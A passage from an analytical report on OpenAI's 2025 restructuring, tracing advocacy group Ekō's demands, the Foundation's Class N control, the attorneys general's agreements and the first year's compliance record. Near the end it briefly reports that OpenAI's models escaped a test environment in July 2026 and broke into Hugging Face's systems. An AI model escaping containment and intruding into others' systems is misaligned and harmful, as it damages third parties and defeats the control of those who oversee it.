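The change, a concession to critics concerned about control, undercut part of the petition. OpenAI could now argue to those seeking compensation that a valuation based on a change of control was pointless, because control was not changing hands. But according to the same letter, the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for shares in the PBC. Those interests included the claim on profits above the cap, which still had to be valued regardless of who appointed the board.

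In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI was still disputing this point, writing in Fortune (2026) that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Jennings's office had hired an investment bank to analyse the transaction, but that analysis was not a public appraisal.

OpenAI's lawyers said that the nonprofit had received fair market value for the 2019 transfer as a stake in the new company, based on an independent valuation requested by its board. If so, this is a good reply to the charge that the nonprofit lost assets without compensation, but the lawyers did not disclose the figure or name the valuer. They also said that OpenAI had reported the change to Bonta's office, citing an annual filing dated 30 November 2020, about 20 months after the company announced the new structure. The petitioners had argued that California law required OpenAI to report the transfer, and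 a filing that late does little to show that it gave proper notice.

OpenAI also rejected the comparison with health care conversions. Those relied on a California statute about nonprofits that operate or control health facilities, and OpenAI is not one. This is a fair legal point, and it means Bonta could not have copied the 1990s procedure. But it doesn't defeat the petition, because the petitioners based Bonta's authority on his general powers over charities and used the health care conversions mainly as a model for the remedy.

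The lawyers were similarly selective about the case law. They pointed out that one of the petitioners' cases concerned fraudulent telemarketers and two others concerned charities whose assets had allegedly gone to their own members, none of which looks much like OpenAI. But they did not discuss *Queen of Angels*, the most awkward case for a company that had proposed to replace its nonprofit's control of AGI with charitable work in health care and education. The May plan made that case less pressing, since the nonprofit would keep control as well as fund good causes.

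OpenAI probably had the stronger argument about tax. The petitioners claimed that the nonprofit was violating its tax-exempt status by letting investors profit. OpenAI replied that charities may own businesses that benefit private parties, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla's company has no outside shareholders. Still, Bonta's office had already said, when it turned down a request from Musk, that such tax questions were a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

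### What Ekō signed

After the May announcement, groups seeking conflicting remedies jointly asked OpenAI to be more open about its plans. Not for Private Gain, EyesOnOpenAI and The Midas Project published a joint letter on 4 August 2025. According to Encode (2025), more than 100 people and groups signed it, including Hinton, the writer and actor Stephen Fry and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner. The signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether it would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether it planned to commercialize AGI. They also asked about the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary. Signatories could support these requests without deciding whether the nonprofit should be strengthened, paid off or dissolved.

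Ekō did not sign the April petition and is not among the signatories printed with Not for Private Gain's letter. It may have signed the August letter, but Encode named only that letter's more prominent supporters, and Ekō was not one of them.

There is also no public record of Ekō sending Bonta or Jennings a letter or legal filing about the restructuring, though it may have written to them privately. The only evidence that it pressed them comes from its side's statements to the press and to its members.

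## What OpenAI changed in 2025, measured against Ekō's demands

### The May 2025 plan and Ekō's reaction

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of its original proposal. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also own a large share of it. OpenAI kept most of the rest of the proposal, under which the for-profit would become a PBC and investors and employees would get ordinary shares in it. It also said explicitly that it would remove the profit cap.

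Sam Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This is an odd reason to remove a cap, because if competition keeps profits too low to reach it, investors lose nothing by keeping it. Investors in the October 2024 round had wanted the limits lifted, presumably because they thought they might reach them.

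OpenAI left important details open, including the size of the nonprofit's stake, which Bret Taylor would not disclose to reporters (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Taylor did say that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own directors at first. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described Altman as "only partway toward his goal" of separating the company from the nonprofit. That is fair about control, but OpenAI got most of what it wanted on the money, and Altman told reporters that the new plan was "well over the bar" for raising capital.

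Emma Ruby-Sachs, Ekō's executive director, called the announcement "a welcome step in the right direction" in the statement that Sumaina reported. But Ruby-Sachs objected that without a profit cap, more executives and investors would get "obscenely rich". Ruby-Sachs argued that this made it more important for control of OpenAI's daily operations to carry a "primary, legally enforceable fiduciary duty to the mission".

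The nonprofit's directors already had such a duty, but a PBC's directors normally do not. If the nonprofit only appointed the PBC's board, the strict duty would not apply to the people running the company.

### What made OpenAI change its mind

OpenAI wrote that it had decided to keep nonprofit control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice more bluntly attributed the decision to their "engagement and prompting". Both had reasons to credit the officials, since OpenAI still needed them not to object and Jennings wanted to show results. But their account is consistent with the leverage that SoftBank's deadline gave both officials.

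OpenAI did not name the civic leaders. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI has called itself "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation and therefore behind the reversal. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI four months before the coalition's formal petition, so the petition cannot have started the investigation. The lobbying may have begun earlier, though. The Chronicle of Philanthropy dates the campaign by nonprofits, labor advocates and foundations to when OpenAI first explored weakening nonprofit control.

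Elon Musk may also have influenced the decision. A federal judge had sent part of Musk's lawsuit to trial the week before the announcement. In February 2025, after Musk bid for the nonprofit's assets, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit that could fend off a hostile takeover, according to a Financial Times report cited in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If the report was right, then about two months before Ekō's first known contact with the company, OpenAI already had a selfish reason to leave the nonprofit with power over the board.

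None of these accounts names Ekō. O'Brien and Beaty mentioned former employees and "other charities" among those who had petitioned the officials. Not for Private Gain thanked EyesOnOpenAI, former employees and "all the other public advocates", which could include Ekō. OpenAI knew about Ekō's campaign, but Ekō had been in touch with the company for only about a month before the reversal, and none of its other steps has an earlier known date. The campaign may have added a little to the general pressure, but there is no evidence that it did more.

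### The October 2025 recapitalization

In September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion. When the deal closed on 28 October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the new OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

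The Foundation is therefore not the largest shareholder, but it controls the PBC through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. Under the agreement that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them, as long as it keeps its Class N shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board.

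Other shareholders did get some power over directors. According to Not for Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against removal, about nine-tenths of all the other shares would have to vote in favor. That fraction would fall if OpenAI issued new shares and the Foundation's percentage dropped.

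On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures and halt a model's release. Zico Kolter, an AI researcher, chairs the committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the PBC's meetings as an observer.

The other seven Foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both boards when the deal closed. One of them was Adebayo Ogunlesi, the director Ekō's coalition had asked to block the transition. OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously, so Ogunlesi presumably voted for them.

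The attorneys general kept a role. Under the California agreement, senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. He can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to sue, but he has no explicit veto.

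### Ekō's demands and what became of them

Ekō does not appear to have commented publicly on the October terms. Its demands are known from its Manifund proposal and from what Ruby-Sachs said in May.

| Ekō's demand | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the conversion | Partly met | The nonprofit kept control, but the business became a PBC with ordinary shares |
| An enforceable duty to the mission | Partly met | The mission has strict priority only on safety and security |
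| Keep the profit cap | Refused | Investors' returns have no limit |
| Public oversight | Partly met | Two attorneys general monitor OpenAI, mostly in private |
| Transparency | Partly met | The PBC must report every year, but important terms remain secret |
| A nonprofit with influence and resources | Resources met, influence uncertain | The Foundation is rich, but nearly the same people sit on both boards |

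Whether the conversion was stopped depends on what counts as a conversion. Ekō wanted to preserve OpenAI's "nonprofit status and/or public-interest mission", and both survived on paper. But the coalition behind the petition also objected to OpenAI becoming a public benefit corporation, and that change went ahead.

The duty to the mission falls well short of what Ruby-Sachs asked for. The PBC's directors may weigh the mission against profit in most daily decisions, such as those about prices, products and hiring. Not for Private Gain regretted that the duty did not explicitly cover lobbying, for example. Its reach depends largely on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Within that area, though, the duty can be enforced. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well,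 but at OpenAI two attorneys general can hold a charity's directors to their promise. California can also take disputes over its agreement to a San Francisco court.

Ekō lost outright on the profit cap. Its Manifund proposal aimed, among other things, to share the wealth that AI creates, and suggested a windfall tax as one way to do so. In place of its claim on profits above the cap, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. From the closing valuation of about $500 billion, such a rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion if OpenAI issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive under the warrant.

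The Foundation may still be better off in most scenarios. Its earlier stake was reportedly about 2 percent plus any profits above the cap, and 26 percent is worth far more unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the cap was designed for. Not for Private Gain also raised the concern that a warrant tied to rapid growth would tempt the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. And a bigger stake for the Foundation doesn't address Ruby-Sachs's complaint about how much investors could make.

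Public oversight is harder to compare with what existed before. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, so the attorneys general could in principle question almost anything it did, but they had no scheduled meetings. They now have regular meetings but can question less. The public gets one yearly report on the PBC's progress toward its mission. OpenAI has not published several documents that would show how much power the Foundation has, including the 2024 board resolution that defines the safety committee's authority.

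The Foundation can afford to act. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had committed it to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation is also entitled to free help from the PBC's staff and technology, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation's influence over AGI shrank, however. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation now has no such right beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors. Ekō had argued that nonprofit governance of AGI could change the course of history, so this may be its largest loss after the removal of the profit cap.

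### Was it a good deal?

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their purpose, prioritized safety, and stayed in California. The commitment to stay in California, which the agreement lists first, is good for the state's economy but has little to do with a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. Jennings said she had wanted the mission to take priority over the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the deal to treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

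The strongest point in the officials' favor is that OpenAI's original proposal would have left them almost no say over the business. Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on that proposal, but still said the restructuring ran against OpenAI's charitable mission.

Public Citizen, which had wanted the nonprofit dissolved, was much harsher. In its *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Robert Weissman said the deal entrenched an arrangement in which the nonprofit served "at the beck and call" of the for-profit. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also doubted that the nonprofit would have more than nominal control.

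The critics' best evidence is the shared board, because the power to fire directors means little if the people who hold it would be firing themselves. To address this, the agreement requires annual training on directors' duties, which the PBC's own compliance officer helps to provide, and a second director who serves only the Foundation. These measures look weak next to the financial interests involved. But what the critics wanted would probably have required a lawsuit, which the attorneys general could have lost.

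Bonta's office wrote that, in making the agreement, it was relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, including its claim that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. If those turned out to be false, Bonta would have grounds to reopen the agreement.

### The first year

EyesOnOpenAI asked him to do so in May 2026. In its letter, the coalition cited evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, including text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation's governance was independent enough.

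The trial did not undo the restructuring. Musk's lawyer had promised to keep fighting it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), but in September 2026 the Foundation still held its Class N shares and its power over the PBC's board. The testimony gave outsiders a rare look at how the arrangement worked. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part that "ensures safety", although the nonprofit is supposed to have the final word on safety.

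A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

Not for Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements that September. Of 20 commitments, it rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, often because there was no public evidence of noncompliance. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The Foundation had no chief executive and no known staff for overseeing the PBC. The PBC had not yet published its first annual report, which was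 due soon.

OpenAI met one outstanding commitment on 9 September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year review apparently by EyesOnOpenAI, called this "the bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. By then Bonta's office was investigating the Hugging Face incident.

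By December 2026, the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its control of the company may be less secure than its wealth. On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The company has since filed its initial paperwork. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's rights will survive the listing.
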